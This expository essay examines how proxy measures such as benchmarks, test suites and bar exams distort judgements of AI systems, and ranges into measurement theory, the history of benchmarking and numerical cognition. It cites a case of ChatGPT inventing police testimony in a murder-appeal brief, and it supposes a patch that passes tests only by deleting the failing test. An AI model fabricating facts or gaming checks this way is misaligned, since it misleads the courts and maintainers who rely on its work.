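# Proxy measures and how they distort evaluations of intelligent systems

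## What is a proxy measure, and what does it stand in for?

A proxy measure, or proxy for short, is an observable quantity that people use in place of something they cannot observe or cannot easily judge. Economists use output per head as a proxy for the standard of living. Climatologists infer the temperatures of past centuries from the width of tree rings. An exam mark stands in for what a student knows, and an artificial intelligence (AI) system's score on a set of test questions stands in for what the system can do.

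Suppose a program crashes whenever somebody opens an empty file, and a volunteer or an AI system writes a patch, a short change to the code meant to fix the crash. One way to judge the patch is to ask a maintainer, one of the people who look after the project and decide what goes into it. She reads the patch and checks whether it removes the cause of the crash or only hides it, whether it will break something elsewhere, and whether the next programmer will understand it. The other way is to run the project's test suite, a collection of small programs that feed known inputs to the code and compare the results with the expected output. The suite returns pass or fail in a minute and needs no maintainer.

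*Quality* means how good the patch is by the standard that matters to the people who will rely on it. The maintainer's reading is *direct assessment*, in which a competent person judges the work itself. The test result, pass or fail, is a proxy for quality. Suppose a researcher collects five hundred such faults, adds a rule for counting passes, and gives the same faults to several AI systems. That collection is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. The *grader* is whatever turns an answer into a mark. Here it is the test suite, but it could be a person or another AI model. The researcher probably cares little about the five hundred patches themselves and wants to know about something like programming ability. That ability is a *construct*, the property an evaluation is about, which nobody can observe directly.

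The same pass mark therefore stands in for both the quality of one patch and the ability of the system that wrote it. A system may produce an excellent patch because the original fix was in its training data. In that case, the patch is very weak evidence of how well the system would do on a fault that nobody has fixed yet.

### From the phenomenon to the claim

Several steps separate a construct from a headline about it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models (LLMs), the text-producing programs behind products such as ChatGPT, and sorted its findings under four links: the phenomenon, which is its word for the construct; the task that stands for the phenomenon; the metric that scores the task; and the claim that somebody draws from the metric. In its worked example, GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems,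 the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is "exact match", which counts an answer only if it is the same as the stored one. The claim is whatever researchers or their readers then conclude about mathematical reasoning.

In the patch example, the phenomenon is the ability to repair software, the task is to fix five hundred old faults, the metric is the share of patches that pass their tests, and the claim might be that the system can take over a maintainer's repair work.

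A chain like this can fail at any link. The first is the definition of the phenomenon, on which people do not always agree. About 78% of the benchmarks in the review defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The task may also be an unrepresentative sample of the phenomenon. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The competition's questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle awkward ones. The metric can cause problems too. Exact matching was at least part of the scoring in 81.3% of the benchmarks, while 17.1% made some use of a language model as judge and 13.0% of human raters. Exact matching takes little compute and applies the same rule to every model, but under a strict version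 a model that writes "forty-two" where the key has "42" loses the mark even though its arithmetic is correct.

Then there is the claim, which I suspect causes more confusion than the other three.

 

Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be a generally valid benchmark for performance on grade-school maths questions, though scores have probably risen because the questions leaked into training data. The problem arises when people treat those scores as a measure of logical reasoning. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Measurement to Meaning*, using the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school pupils. Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 olympiad problems. This is fairly good evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but hardly any evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because expert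 reasoning includes a great deal that olympiad problems don't test.

### Reliability and validity

Psychological testing distinguishes reliability from validity. *Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports the claim that someone draws from a score. Salaudeen and colleagues take this definition of validity from the professional standards for educational and psychological tests. It makes validity a property of the claim and its evidence rather than of the test. Some measurement theorists disagree, but the definition is practical because a benchmark that cannot support a grand claim may still be useful for supporting a modest one.

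An invented example shows how far a proxy can diverge from what it stands in for. Suppose we have ten patches, five good and five bad, and we know which are which. We use three measures to sort the patches into good and bad, applying each measure twice.

| Measure | Same verdict both times | Correct verdicts each time |
|---|---|---|
| Is the patch under 50 lines long? | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Does it pass the test suite? | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
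| Does the maintainer accept it? | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Line count measures length perfectly and gives the same answer every time, but it is no better than a coin flip as a guide to quality. The test suite is just as repeatable and much more useful, but it lets through two bad patches, perhaps because nobody wrote a test for what they break. In real projects, maintainers also reject patches that pass their tests. The maintainer is the best judge of the three, even though she changes her mind about two patches between Monday and Friday.

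Reliability still matters because it limits how accurate the maintainer can be. Whenever her two verdicts on a patch differ, one of them must be wrong. She changed her mind about two patches, so at least two of her twenty verdicts are wrong, and her average accuracy cannot exceed 90%, which is what she achieves here. If she had changed her mind about six patches, it could not exceed 70%. However, consistency does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, as the line count shows.

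The table also applies only if nobody writes patches with the measure in mind. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people use it as a target.

### A proxy for people, applied to machines

A claim based on the same test can be sound for one population and unsound for another. The standard example is the bar examination, which most American law graduates must pass to practise. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a paper about a Polish legal examination, describes the uniform version of the bar examination as having three parts: multiple-choice questions, essays, and a performance test with tasks such as drafting a memorandum or a letter to a client.

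When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a bar exam score around the 90th percentile. Others have since disputed the percentile, but even if it was right, it would not by itself show that GPT-4 was a better lawyer than most lawyers. The same inference is more reasonable for a human candidate, because the exam tests a few skills that people usually have together with the others a lawyer needs. Someone who can recall the rules of evidence and apply them to new facts can usually also remember what a client said last week, and be trusted not to make up witnesses. Examiners don't test whether candidates make up witnesses, because hardly any human candidate would fail.

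Software can pass a bar exam without the other skills we would expect of a person who passed. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a blog post from the GPT-4 period, lists what the model lacked when it passed: memory, reliable extended reasoning, and the ability to stick to known facts. It passed by drawing on a huge store of memorised material. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, written at the model's release, adds that bar exams give too much weight to subject knowledge, where language models are strong, and too little to practical skill. Newer models have closed some of those gaps, but finding out which ones requires testing for them directly, because GPT-4 passed the exam despite having them all.

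Courts have had to deal with the result. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined a defence lawyer US$5,000 over a brief in a murder appeal. He had given ChatGPT the case materials and expected a dependable summary. According to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, a Reuters story, the filing contained police testimony from witnesses who did not exist. Sugar (2026), in *A Spoonful Of Sugar*, a column for litigators, cites a database with 1,870 cases of AI fabrication in legal filings worldwide by 11 August 2026. This count has no denominator, so it gives no error rate, and it mixes many models of different ages, but it shows that the failure is familiar. The New Mexico lawyer was licensed and still did not check the brief, so the examination does not screen people for everything either.

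*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled comparison from India. The leading models of the time consistently cleared the pass marks on objective legal exams and often matched the top human scorers. On long-form answers, which lawyers graded blind, no model beat the best human. That alone shows little, since most human lawyers wouldn't either. The graders' notes are more informative, with repeated mentions of lapses in procedure and format, in the handling of legal authorities, and in the voice and structure that a particular court expects.

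Psychometricians, the specialists in psychological measurement, have a formal version of the worry. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare the practice with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm: the device may well show a number, but a zero would not mean that the robot had died. They write the score on a test item as

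*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ

where *ξ* is the hidden trait, *λ*ᵢ is how strongly the item responds to it, *α*ᵢ is a baseline and *ε*ᵢ is noise. A test has *measurement invariance* for a group if members of the group at any given level of the trait have the same distribution of scores as everyone else at that level. In symbols, *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*) for every score, every trait level *y* and the group *g* in question. Without that property, equal scores need not mean equal amounts of the trait.

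Suppose, with invented numbers, that legal competence runs from 0 to 10 and that a human candidate's expected mark is 40 plus 5 for each point of competence. Suppose also that a model trained on a vast amount of legal text starts from 75 and gains only 2.5 per point. A mark of 80 then indicates a competence of 8 for the human but only 2 for the model. Even this example is generous to the test, because it assumes that one scale of "legal competence" fits both people and programs, which Sühr and colleagues think nobody should take for granted.

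In personality testing, a program's score can look human for mechanical reasons. Suppose a program answers 4 out of 5, "agree", to every statement, including both that it is talkative and that it is quiet. The scoring rule reverses the answer about being quiet, so 4 becomes 2 and the average is 3. In one reference sample, human averages ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, depending on the trait.

Bar scores may still be useful for comparing models, since models with higher scores may also write better briefs. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that training methods which raise results on several benchmarks tend to help on new real-world tasks. But someone has to establish the association between scores and briefs in models, because it does not carry over from law graduates.

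Among law graduates, the association between examination results and competence is less certain than the standard example suggests. A defence of the examination in The Bar Examiner, the bar examiners' own magazine, makes only the limited claim that a pass does not guarantee success in practice but a lack of competence puts clients at risk. Researchers in Nevada compared new lawyers' scores with ratings of their work. According to UC Law SF, the San Francisco law school where one of the researchers works, scores bore little relationship to performance, and nearly half of those who failed at the first attempt did as well as those who passed, or better. Roughly half would be expected to match the typical passer even if the examination carried no information about performance, so this result gives it little support. However, everybody in the comparison was practising law, so those who failed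 at first had later passed. The comparison excludes candidates who never passed, who are the people the examination exists to keep out.

### The expert as an instrument

Direct assessment can also be wrong, so it is an imperfect standard for checking proxies. The table of patches could include a column of correct verdicts only because its numbers were invented. In a real project, the closest substitute is the maintainer's opinion, and she can be tired or wrong. She also has to forecast how the program will behave over the next few years, which is what users care about, with only the patch to go on.

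Bean and colleagues had this problem in their own review. They had 29 experts fill in a questionnaire about the benchmarks, and a second expert repeated the work for a random sample of 46 papers. Average agreement was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random answers would produce. On a question with two possible answers, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. The experts were reading papers in their own field with a shared codebook, so it seems unwise to expect much better agreement from two maintainers who read the same patch without one.

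Direct assessment is therefore a matter of degree. The maintainer's reading is more direct than the test suite, and a year of trouble-free use would be more direct still. Her advantage over the suite is that she can notice a fault nobody thought to write a test for, which also makes her hard to replace. Second Thoughts considered measuring AI progress by the share of open requests on public software projects that a system could resolve, and looked at freezing a set of those requests so that later systems would face the same ones. The frozen set could easily include copies of the code and the requests but not the maintainers, so the test would need some other way to judge the answers.

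## Why do evaluators who cannot judge quality turn to numbers?

When a software project loses its maintainer, the remaining volunteers can still run its test suite, so they have an obvious reason to rely on the results. Evaluators also use proxies for reasons other than lack of expertise. In some of the best-documented cases, they could judge the work, but other people did not trust their judgment. Sometimes an evaluator has to rank things that have little in common, or simply finds a figure easier to use than a description. These causes often occur together, but they call for different remedies. More training would help a reviewer who does not understand a paper, but it would do little for an engineer whose judgment others do not trust.

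### Judgement that outsiders will not accept

Porter, a historian of science, made the best-known argument about distrust in his book *Trust in Numbers* and restated it in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996). He thinks social scientists use statistics as much to be like accountants as to be like physicists, which is the reason they usually give. Private judgement that is hard to explain works well in a small group whose members know each other, but a large public that will never meet the expert wants explicit rules that should give the same answer whoever applies them. For this reason, he calls quantification a "technology of distance".

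One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and other flood defences. People had long expected public works to be worth more than they cost, but the Corps could be relaxed about the calculation because the congressmen who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts and did not check the figures closely. In 1936 Congress passed a law requiring the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before building it. Congress also provided far more money, which attracted stronger opposition. Electricity companies objected to power from public dams, and railways objected to canals. Their representatives asked at hearings how the Corps had forecast freight traffic and what interest rates it had assumed. They rarely won, but they made it much harder for the Corps to defend a decision by appealing to its engineers' judgement.

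Conflict inside the government did more damage. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice between them depended on the balance between flood-control and irrigation benefits, but the agencies calculated benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight went on for more than a decade. Uniform methods seemed the only way to avoid another such fight, so the agencies gave up some of their autonomy and increasingly relied on academic economists to apply the rules.

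The engineers turned to numbers because their audience distrusted them, not because anyone lacked knowledge about dams. The distrust was partly deserved, since the older arrangement relied on patronage. It also explains why such rules become rigid, because opponents can attack any discretion a formula allows.

Porter finds a similar pattern in American accountancy. In the 1920s and 1930s, some leading accountants argued that figures alone often mislead, and that investors would do better to rely on a professional's opinion of a company. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence without standard accounts, and the accountants largely lost the argument. Porter sees their dependence on standard figures as a sign that the profession was weak, because people of higher standing are allowed to use their own judgment. Case histories like these cannot show how often distrust is the decisive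 cause, and he concedes that people will use numbers wherever money is involved, even without distrust.

AI research went through something similar. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) draws on interviews with senior researchers about the history of natural language processing (NLP), the study of programs that handle human language. They remembered a field that once centred on a few American institutions, with government funding that required no deliverables. Researchers showed each other small demonstrations and judged them by eye. One recalled the performance metric as "Oh my God it does that?" Another described the field as "higher trust", and a third remembered that everybody at the conferences knew everybody else. The interviewees did well in that small circle, so their recollections may be too favourable, but they fit Porter's account of where informal judgement works.

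### Putting unlike things on one scale

The Kings River dispute would have been difficult even if everyone had been trustworthy, because dry streets in a town and water for a farm are different goods, and somebody had to decide how much of one to give up for the other. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens use the term *commensuration* for comparing different things by a common metric. Cost-benefit analysis uses money as the common metric, and a university uses marks when it ranks a chemist against a historian.

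Commensuration turns differences in kind into differences in amount. Suppose a company has to choose between two coding assistants and asks its senior programmers to score them. Assistant A gets 90 out of 100 for correct code and 50 for readable code, while Assistant B gets 70 and 80. To combine each assistant's scores into one number, the company has to decide how much correctness matters relative to readability. A wins by 78 to 73 if correctness gets 70% of the weight, but B wins by 75 to 70 if the weights are equal. A wins whenever correctness gets more than 60%. The programmers' scores don't determine what the weights should be, so whoever sets the weights also chooses the winner, perhaps without knowing it.

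The common scale also has advantages. Once the company has fixed the weights, a clerk can rank fifty assistants, and a losing supplier can check the sum. *More than Marketing?* (2024) traces benchmarks back to tests of computer hardware, which buyers needed as the range of machines grew. According to the paper, public bodies rely heavily on standardised tests because they must compare potential suppliers fairly and thoroughly, while private firms may settle for something cheaper and less rigorous. A private buyer is accountable mostly to itself for a poor choice, but a public buyer may have to explain its choice to the suppliers it rejected, so it also has Porter's problem.

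Scientists have usually judged research without a common scale. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research, contrast *organic* evaluation with *formal* evaluation. In organic evaluation, a few reviewers decide whether a paper should appear, and then the whole field gradually decides what it is worth by using it or ignoring it. Researchers weigh novelty, robustness, cost and much else, and nobody has to specify how much novelty makes up for a given cost. In formal evaluation, a central authority uses a standard procedure to judge work by one value or a small set of values. Biologists may argue for years over a theory about a class of bacteria, but once doctors want to base a treatment on it, everyone wants a clear trial result quickly.

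People can also refuse to put different qualities on a common scale. A hiring committee may argue its way to a decision about four finalists without agreeing on a total score, but it would struggle to do the same with four thousand applications.

### Numbers are easier to compare

The evaluators described so far had a reason to want a number. Experiments suggest that people also give a number extra weight without any such reason, just because it is there. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In a preregistered experiment, researchers record their plans before collecting the data.

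In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between two imaginary hotels. Hotel Milton cost $100 a night and had a rating of 3, while Hotel Luxe cost $400 and had a rating of 5. Half the participants saw the ratings as figures and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as figures and the ratings as rows of stars. Everyone knew the possible range of prices and ratings, so they could work out what each symbol was worth. Of those who saw the ratings as figures, 51.6% chose Hotel Luxe, compared with 33.0% of those who saw the prices as figures.

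Four cash symbols may simply look like less money than "$400", so the researchers also tried words, with an explicit key for turning them into figures. Participants had to promote one of two software engineers. One was more likely to advance through the ranks, and the other was more likely to stay with the company. The 2,000 participants saw these likelihoods in one of four formats:

| What appeared as a number | Share choosing the engineer more likely to advance |
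|---|---|
| Both likelihoods | 27.9% |
| Neither likelihood | 32.7% |
| Only the likelihood of advancement | 44.2% |
| Only the likelihood of staying | 21.8% |

The difference between choices made when both attributes had numbers and when neither did was not statistically significant. Numbers distorted the choice when only one attribute had them, as is usually the case when an evaluator has a benchmark score for one attribute and a colleague's written impressions of the other.

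Chang and colleagues explain the effect by *comparison fluency*, the ease with which people can use information to judge differences. It is easy to subtract 80% from 95%, but harder to say how far "almost certain" is from "very good chance", even with a key. People become more sensitive to the difference they can see easily, so they give that attribute more weight. If this is right, awkward numbers should have less influence. The researchers tested this with a choice between two park projects, one with a greater benefit to the community and one with greater efficiency. Some participants saw scores such as 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same values as 51/68 and 23/92. With the round scores, 84.1% chose the more beneficial project when benefit was numeric and 75.0% when efficiency was. With the awkward fractions, the figures were 72.7% and 78.4%, so the numeric attribute no longer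 had an advantage and the gap reversed.

In a nationally representative sample of 602 American adults, who decided which of two charities would receive a real dollar, a charity's share of choices rose from 25.9% to 56.0% when its stronger attribute was the numeric one. The effect was larger among people with higher *subjective numeracy*, which is how comfortable they feel with numbers, measured on a six-point scale. In a regression, the gap was about 30 percentage points for a person of average comfort, 40 for someone one point above average and 20 for someone one point below. Skill on a numeracy test made no significant difference. These results are a little worrying for AI evaluation, where most people are at ease with figures, although none of these experiments tested benchmark users.

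A follow-up found no sign that participants assumed an attribute was important because it had a number. When choosing between restaurants, 72.4% called cost more important than travel time when cost was numeric, and 76.4% did when travel time was numeric. The effect also doesn't require surrogation, in which people treat a measure as the thing it represents.

Giving extra weight to a number does harm only if the number measures the wrong attribute. In another experiment, participants hired a worker and earned a bonus that depended on how well the worker did in a trivia game. They saw each candidate's scores on a maths game and an angles game, one as a figure and the other as a bar. The maths score was the better predictor of trivia performance. Participants who saw the angles score as a figure earned about 6% less than those who saw the maths score as a figure, who benefited from giving the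 figure extra weight.

These were quick choices between two options, mostly online, and an expert with a week to decide may behave differently. Katy Milkman, one of the researchers, warned in Knowledge at Wharton, her business school's magazine, against choosing, for example, a banana bread recipe rated 4.8 over one rated 4.7 without noticing that the higher-rated one contains nuts.

### Funders who could not tell progress from a good demonstration

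Shared tests became the normal way to evaluate AI partly because of an attack on speech recognition. John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, had supervised the team that developed the transistor, so people listened to him. In 1966 a committee he chaired persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later he wrote a letter to an acoustics journal that had an even more devastating effect on speech recognition. Liberman quotes it at length in *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary. Pierce compared the field's attraction to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea. He complained that a typical researcher builds an elaborate system that does very little or "flops in an obscure way", and that nobody learns anything definite from it. He thought glamour blinded funders as much as the researchers they funded.

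A demonstration gives a funder little evidence of how good a system is. The funder sees it transcribe a few sentences correctly, but cannot tell whether it would work for another speaker or whether it is better than the system somebody showed last year.

Pierce wanted engineers to stop working on the general problem until scientists had laid the foundations. Jelinek went to IBM in 1972 to work on speech recognition. Instead of waiting, his group ran competing algorithms on the same training and test material and scored them automatically by a fixed rule. In 1986 Charles Wayne, who was starting a speech programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, extended the competition from algorithms to whole research groups, all with the same material and the same automatic metric.

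Liberman thinks that DARPA's main motive at first was to persuade sceptics that the programme would avoid glamour and deceit. So distrust explains much of DARPA's use of tests, even though this looks like a clear case of funders who lacked the expertise to judge. Many researchers complained that the tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten.

The history of benchmarking also suggests that demand from funders mattered more than invention. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that Bill Highleyman had outlined many of its principles by 1959, in a thesis on recognising handwritten characters. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, benchmarks saw some use in the 1960s, fell out of use in the 1970s and became popular in the late 1980s. Researchers therefore had the method for more than 25 years before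 DARPA, which had the money and authority to insist on it, made it a norm.

DARPA and its researchers then discovered other reasons to keep it. Newcomers could join the field more easily because they received a well-defined task and the data to work on it. Programme managers could point to steady improvement during the decades before speech recognition produced a successful product. Researchers could also test their own work far more often. They could make a small change, see whether the score rose, and build on what worked, which *More than Marketing?* describes as "hill climbing". Liberman credits many small improvements, without any major breakthrough, with making speech recognition and machine translation workable in many applications by 2010. He wrote this in an obituary praising a champion of the method, but people could tell without a benchmark that dictation software had started to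 work.

Drawing on interviews, archives and computational analysis, Koch and Peterson argue that AI made its most dramatic progress after outsiders took over setting its goals, and largely because they did. From the 1950s to the 1980s, government funders gave AI researchers large grants with little oversight, and the field split into camps that could not agree on what progress was. Benchmarking let researchers set that disagreement aside and compare systems by accuracy. But it also brought a narrow idea of progress, in which explainability, simplicity and efficiency counted for little. It is hard to say how much of the success was due to benchmarking, because computers and datasets also grew enormously, and Koch and Peterson treat that growth as the reason that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, took over the field.

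Metrics began as a way to rescue one kind of research and later became a more general condition of funding. One researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* dates the change to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001. In this person's account, earlier grants had paid for crazy ideas that just might lead to a breakthrough, but Tether wanted to see metrics every year.

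### Reviewers with too little time

Peer reviewers, who decide which papers a conference or journal will publish, are supposed to have the expertise that funders lack, but they often don't have time to use it. To assess a new training method directly, a reviewer would have to work out why it should help and perhaps repeat some of the experiments. She can check in a minute whether the paper reports a higher benchmark score than any before it. Anna Rogers and Isabelle Augenstein argued in 2020 that NLP reviewers face a poorly defined task that forces them to compare very different papers, and that they resort to shortcuts, including whether a paper reports the best score so far. Checking the score saves reviewers time and also lets them compare unlike papers on a single scale, which is commensuration.

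More time would not fully solve the problem. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a preprint that covers the same history as Koch and Peterson, points out that deep learning models are opaque. Even a diligent expert can rarely tell from a model's design how well it will work, so she needs the test result. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large deep learning models excelled at it. As those models spread, quality became harder for experts to judge, and researchers relied on benchmarks even more.

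Authors respond to what reviewers reward. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson's observation that if researchers can win prestigious publications only with record accuracy, the safest choice is to slightly improve proven methods. The evidence for all this is mostly argument and interviews. A better test would be to give reviewers the same paper with and without a record score and compare their verdicts.

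A narrow win is also weaker evidence of quality than it looks. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas above leaderboard gains, cites evidence that variation between random seeds can be larger than reported improvements. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices made in training, such as a network's starting values. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's score varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With one run of each, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the new method will score at least 0.3 points higher by luck about one time in three. A reviewer who sees 84.3 in bold above 84.0 therefore learns very little unless the paper also reports repeated runs.

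### When a formula beats the expert

In one large area of psychology, evaluators who rely on numbers usually would not do better with expert judgement, even if they had it. *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, published in 1954 by the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl, reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and a simple statistical rule predicted the same outcomes, such as students' grades or whether a parolee would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the rule did at least as well as the experts. In the 1970s, another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, showed that even crude formulas that put the predictors on a common scale and weighted them equally often beat the experts.

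One reason is consistency. Write an expert's rating as *J* = *S* + *e*, where *S* is the part that follows from the information in the file and *e* is noise, such as the effect of a bad night's sleep. If the noise is unrelated to both *S* and the outcome *Y*, then

corr(*J*, *Y*) = corr(*S*, *Y*) × √(var *S* / var *J*)

Suppose noise makes up 36% of the variance in an expert's ratings. The noise then multiplies their correlation with the outcome by 0.8, the square root of the remaining 64%. A formula that only copied the expert's habits, without the noise, might correlate 0.50 with the outcome, while the expert's ratings would correlate only 0.40. The same kind of noise made the judgments of the maintainer who changed her mind about two patches between Monday and Friday less accurate.

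Equal weights work for a different reason. If good grades, good test results and good references all predict success, most sensible ways of weighting them produce similar rankings. The hard part is knowing which things to look at. Dawes thought experts were good at choosing and coding the relevant information but poor at combining it. A formula need not exclude judgement, because an expert's rating can be one of its inputs.

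Experts in AI have also corrected their views because of numbers. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that many of his colleagues looked down on deep learning until they saw striking results on a benchmark they understood. He means ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. He thinks the change might have taken many more years without such benchmarks. Nobody can check that, but a field relying only on its experts' opinions would have had a weaker reason to change them.

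Meehl's and Dawes's results show that formulas can predict better than experts under certain conditions, not that any number is better than any expert. In the studies Meehl reviewed, researchers eventually learned what had happened to the student or the prisoner, so they could check the formula's and the expert's predictions against the outcome. A formula also needs future cases that resemble the past ones, and predictors that keep their meaning when people know about them. Its advantage over experts is clearest when there are many similar cases and the experts get little or slow feedback on their mistakes. Parole decisions meet these conditions fairly well, but judging a language model by its bar examination score does not, because the link between score and competence was established in human test takers.

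With some effort, a software project could record each patch's test result, its length and the maintainer's rating, wait a year, and note which patches had caused trouble. A formula fitted to several hundred such records might well predict trouble better than the maintainer alone. Without these records, nobody knows how much weight passing the tests deserves, or whether it should override the maintainer's rating.

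Even a well-tested formula has exceptions. Meehl's example was a man whose habits make it very likely that he will go to the cinema tonight, but who has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Meehl also warned that clinicians tend to see broken legs too often, and they lose some of the formula's advantage with every unnecessary exception. Some exceptions are easy to recognise, though. A maintainer who finds that a patch passes the test suite only because it deletes the failing test should reject it.

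## Are classification and quantification primitive forms of thought?

Meehl's and Dawes's formulas reduce a student or a prisoner to a few categories and numbers, and they often predict better than an expert who has read the whole file. Some writers still distrust both classification and quantification. *Classification* means sorting things into kinds, as a test suite sorts patches into passes and failures. *Quantification* means assigning numbers to things so that people can compare or combine them. If both are primitive forms of thought, an evaluator who relies on them may be doing something poorer than judging, even when her predictions are correct.

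"Primitive" can mean early, basic or crude. A form of thought is early if children, other animals or the first human societies had it before other forms. It is basic if other thinking depends on it, and crude if it does badly what a better form of thought would do well. A form of thought can have one of these properties without the others. Sets are basic to modern mathematics, but mathematicians had no theory of them until the nineteenth century. Babies recognise faces very early, but their ability to do so is not crude.

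The claims that classification is primitive and that quantification is primitive usually have different defenders, who don't always mean the same thing by "primitive". Talbott (2001), in *The Trouble with Qualities*, comes closest to holding both, and he means that the operations are crude. He argues that when we recognise a leaf as green, we usually note only that its colour is the same as one we have seen before, which "amounts to little more than counting". The novelist H. G. Wells criticised only classification. In *First and Last Things* (reprinted by HackerNoon), he calls belief in the objective reality of classes "a common innate error of the mind", so he thought classification was both early and crude. The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand thought both operations were basic, and meant this as praise.

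### What comes early

Infants and other animals can tell two large groups of things apart if the difference is big enough. In a 2000 experiment, Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke found that six-month-olds could tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12. Adults show a similar pattern when they have no time to count, with errors that grow in proportion to the number they are estimating. Psychologists call this ability the approximate number sense, and it is the best evidence that quantification comes early.

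The cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez argued in 2017 that this name overstates what infants can do. He reserves "numerical" for exact, symbolic number and calls the infants' ability "quantical". An infant who notices that 16 dots are more than 8 may not know that 16 is exactly one more than 15. Skiing relies on a sense of balance that evolved long before skis, but it would be odd to say that people evolved a capacity for skiing.

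Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder, who studied children in Geneva, thought that a child builds the concept of number from classification and ordering. To count five different toys, she has to treat them as alike, because she is counting them all as toys, but also keep track of each one so that she counts it only once. If she ignores all their other differences, she can tell them apart only by the order in which she counts them.

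Classification seemed to develop slowly. When Piaget and Inhelder asked young children to group things that were alike, some arranged the pieces into a picture of a house or a train. Shown a bunch of flowers that were mostly primroses and asked whether there were more primroses or more flowers, many of the younger children said primroses. They apparently could not think about the whole class and one part of it at the same time. Later psychologists got better answers from younger children by asking simpler questions, so the ages in these studies are doubtful, but the analysis of what counting requires doesn't depend on them.

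Some kinds of sorting may also need schooling. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria showed villagers in Central Asia pictures of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which three belonged together. People with some schooling tended to leave out the log, because the other three are tools. One man, told that somebody else had done this, replied that the person probably had plenty of firewood. Many people without schooling would not leave anything out, because a saw and a hatchet are useless without wood.

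Luria thought these villagers reasoned from practical situations rather than abstract categories. But grouping things that people use together is also classification, and a farmer may reasonably want to know what the grouping is for. The study is better evidence that schools teach people to prefer classifying things by shared definition than that people without schooling don't classify.

The Pirahã, hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, provide a test of whether exact quantity comes before words for it. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) asked Pirahã speakers to describe a growing collection of spools of thread. Everyone used *hói* for a single spool, so it looked like the word for "one". But when the researchers started with ten spools and took them away one at a time, speakers used *hói* for as many as six. The paper concludes that *hói* means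 something like "few" or "fewer", and that the language has no word for any exact quantity.

Before this naming task, they had asked 14 adults to put out as many balloons as there were spools. (Only nine of them did the task with the cup.)

| How the researchers presented the spools | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| In an evenly spaced line, with the balloons alongside | 54 of 56 |
| In a line with irregular groups | 50 of 56 |
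| In a line pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
| In a line, which they then hid | 24 of 56 |
| One by one into a cup that nobody could see into | 12 of 36 |

When participants could easily pair each balloon with a spool, they rarely made mistakes, even with large sets. When they had to remember the quantity or transfer it across the table, they estimated. For sets of four or more, the standard deviation of their answers was about 15 to 21% of the average, depending on the task, or about 1.5 to 2 balloons for a set of ten. The psychologist Peter Gordon had earlier found errors even in the simplest pairing task. Frank and colleagues suspect that those errors occurred because the batteries he used as counters rolled about on an uneven surface.

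They conclude that the Pirahã understand that one extra balloon spoils a match, and that number words are a technology for remembering exact quantities. They do not claim that the Pirahã mentally represent, say, exactly eight, since a person can put one balloon beside each spool without doing so. *Language as a Cognitive Technology* (Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson, 2008) found that Americans perform similarly when they cannot count.

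Other researchers give language a larger role. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* interprets the Pirahã studies as a clear case in which language is fundamental to recognizing exact quantities above three. In *Exact number concepts depend on language*, Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi defend the claim in their title with a later non-verbal test among the Tsimane', an indigenous people of Bolivia. Edward Gibson also worked on both Pirahã papers, so the two sides overlap. No one on either side thinks that adults can reliably remember large exact quantities without a counting system or some other learned technique.

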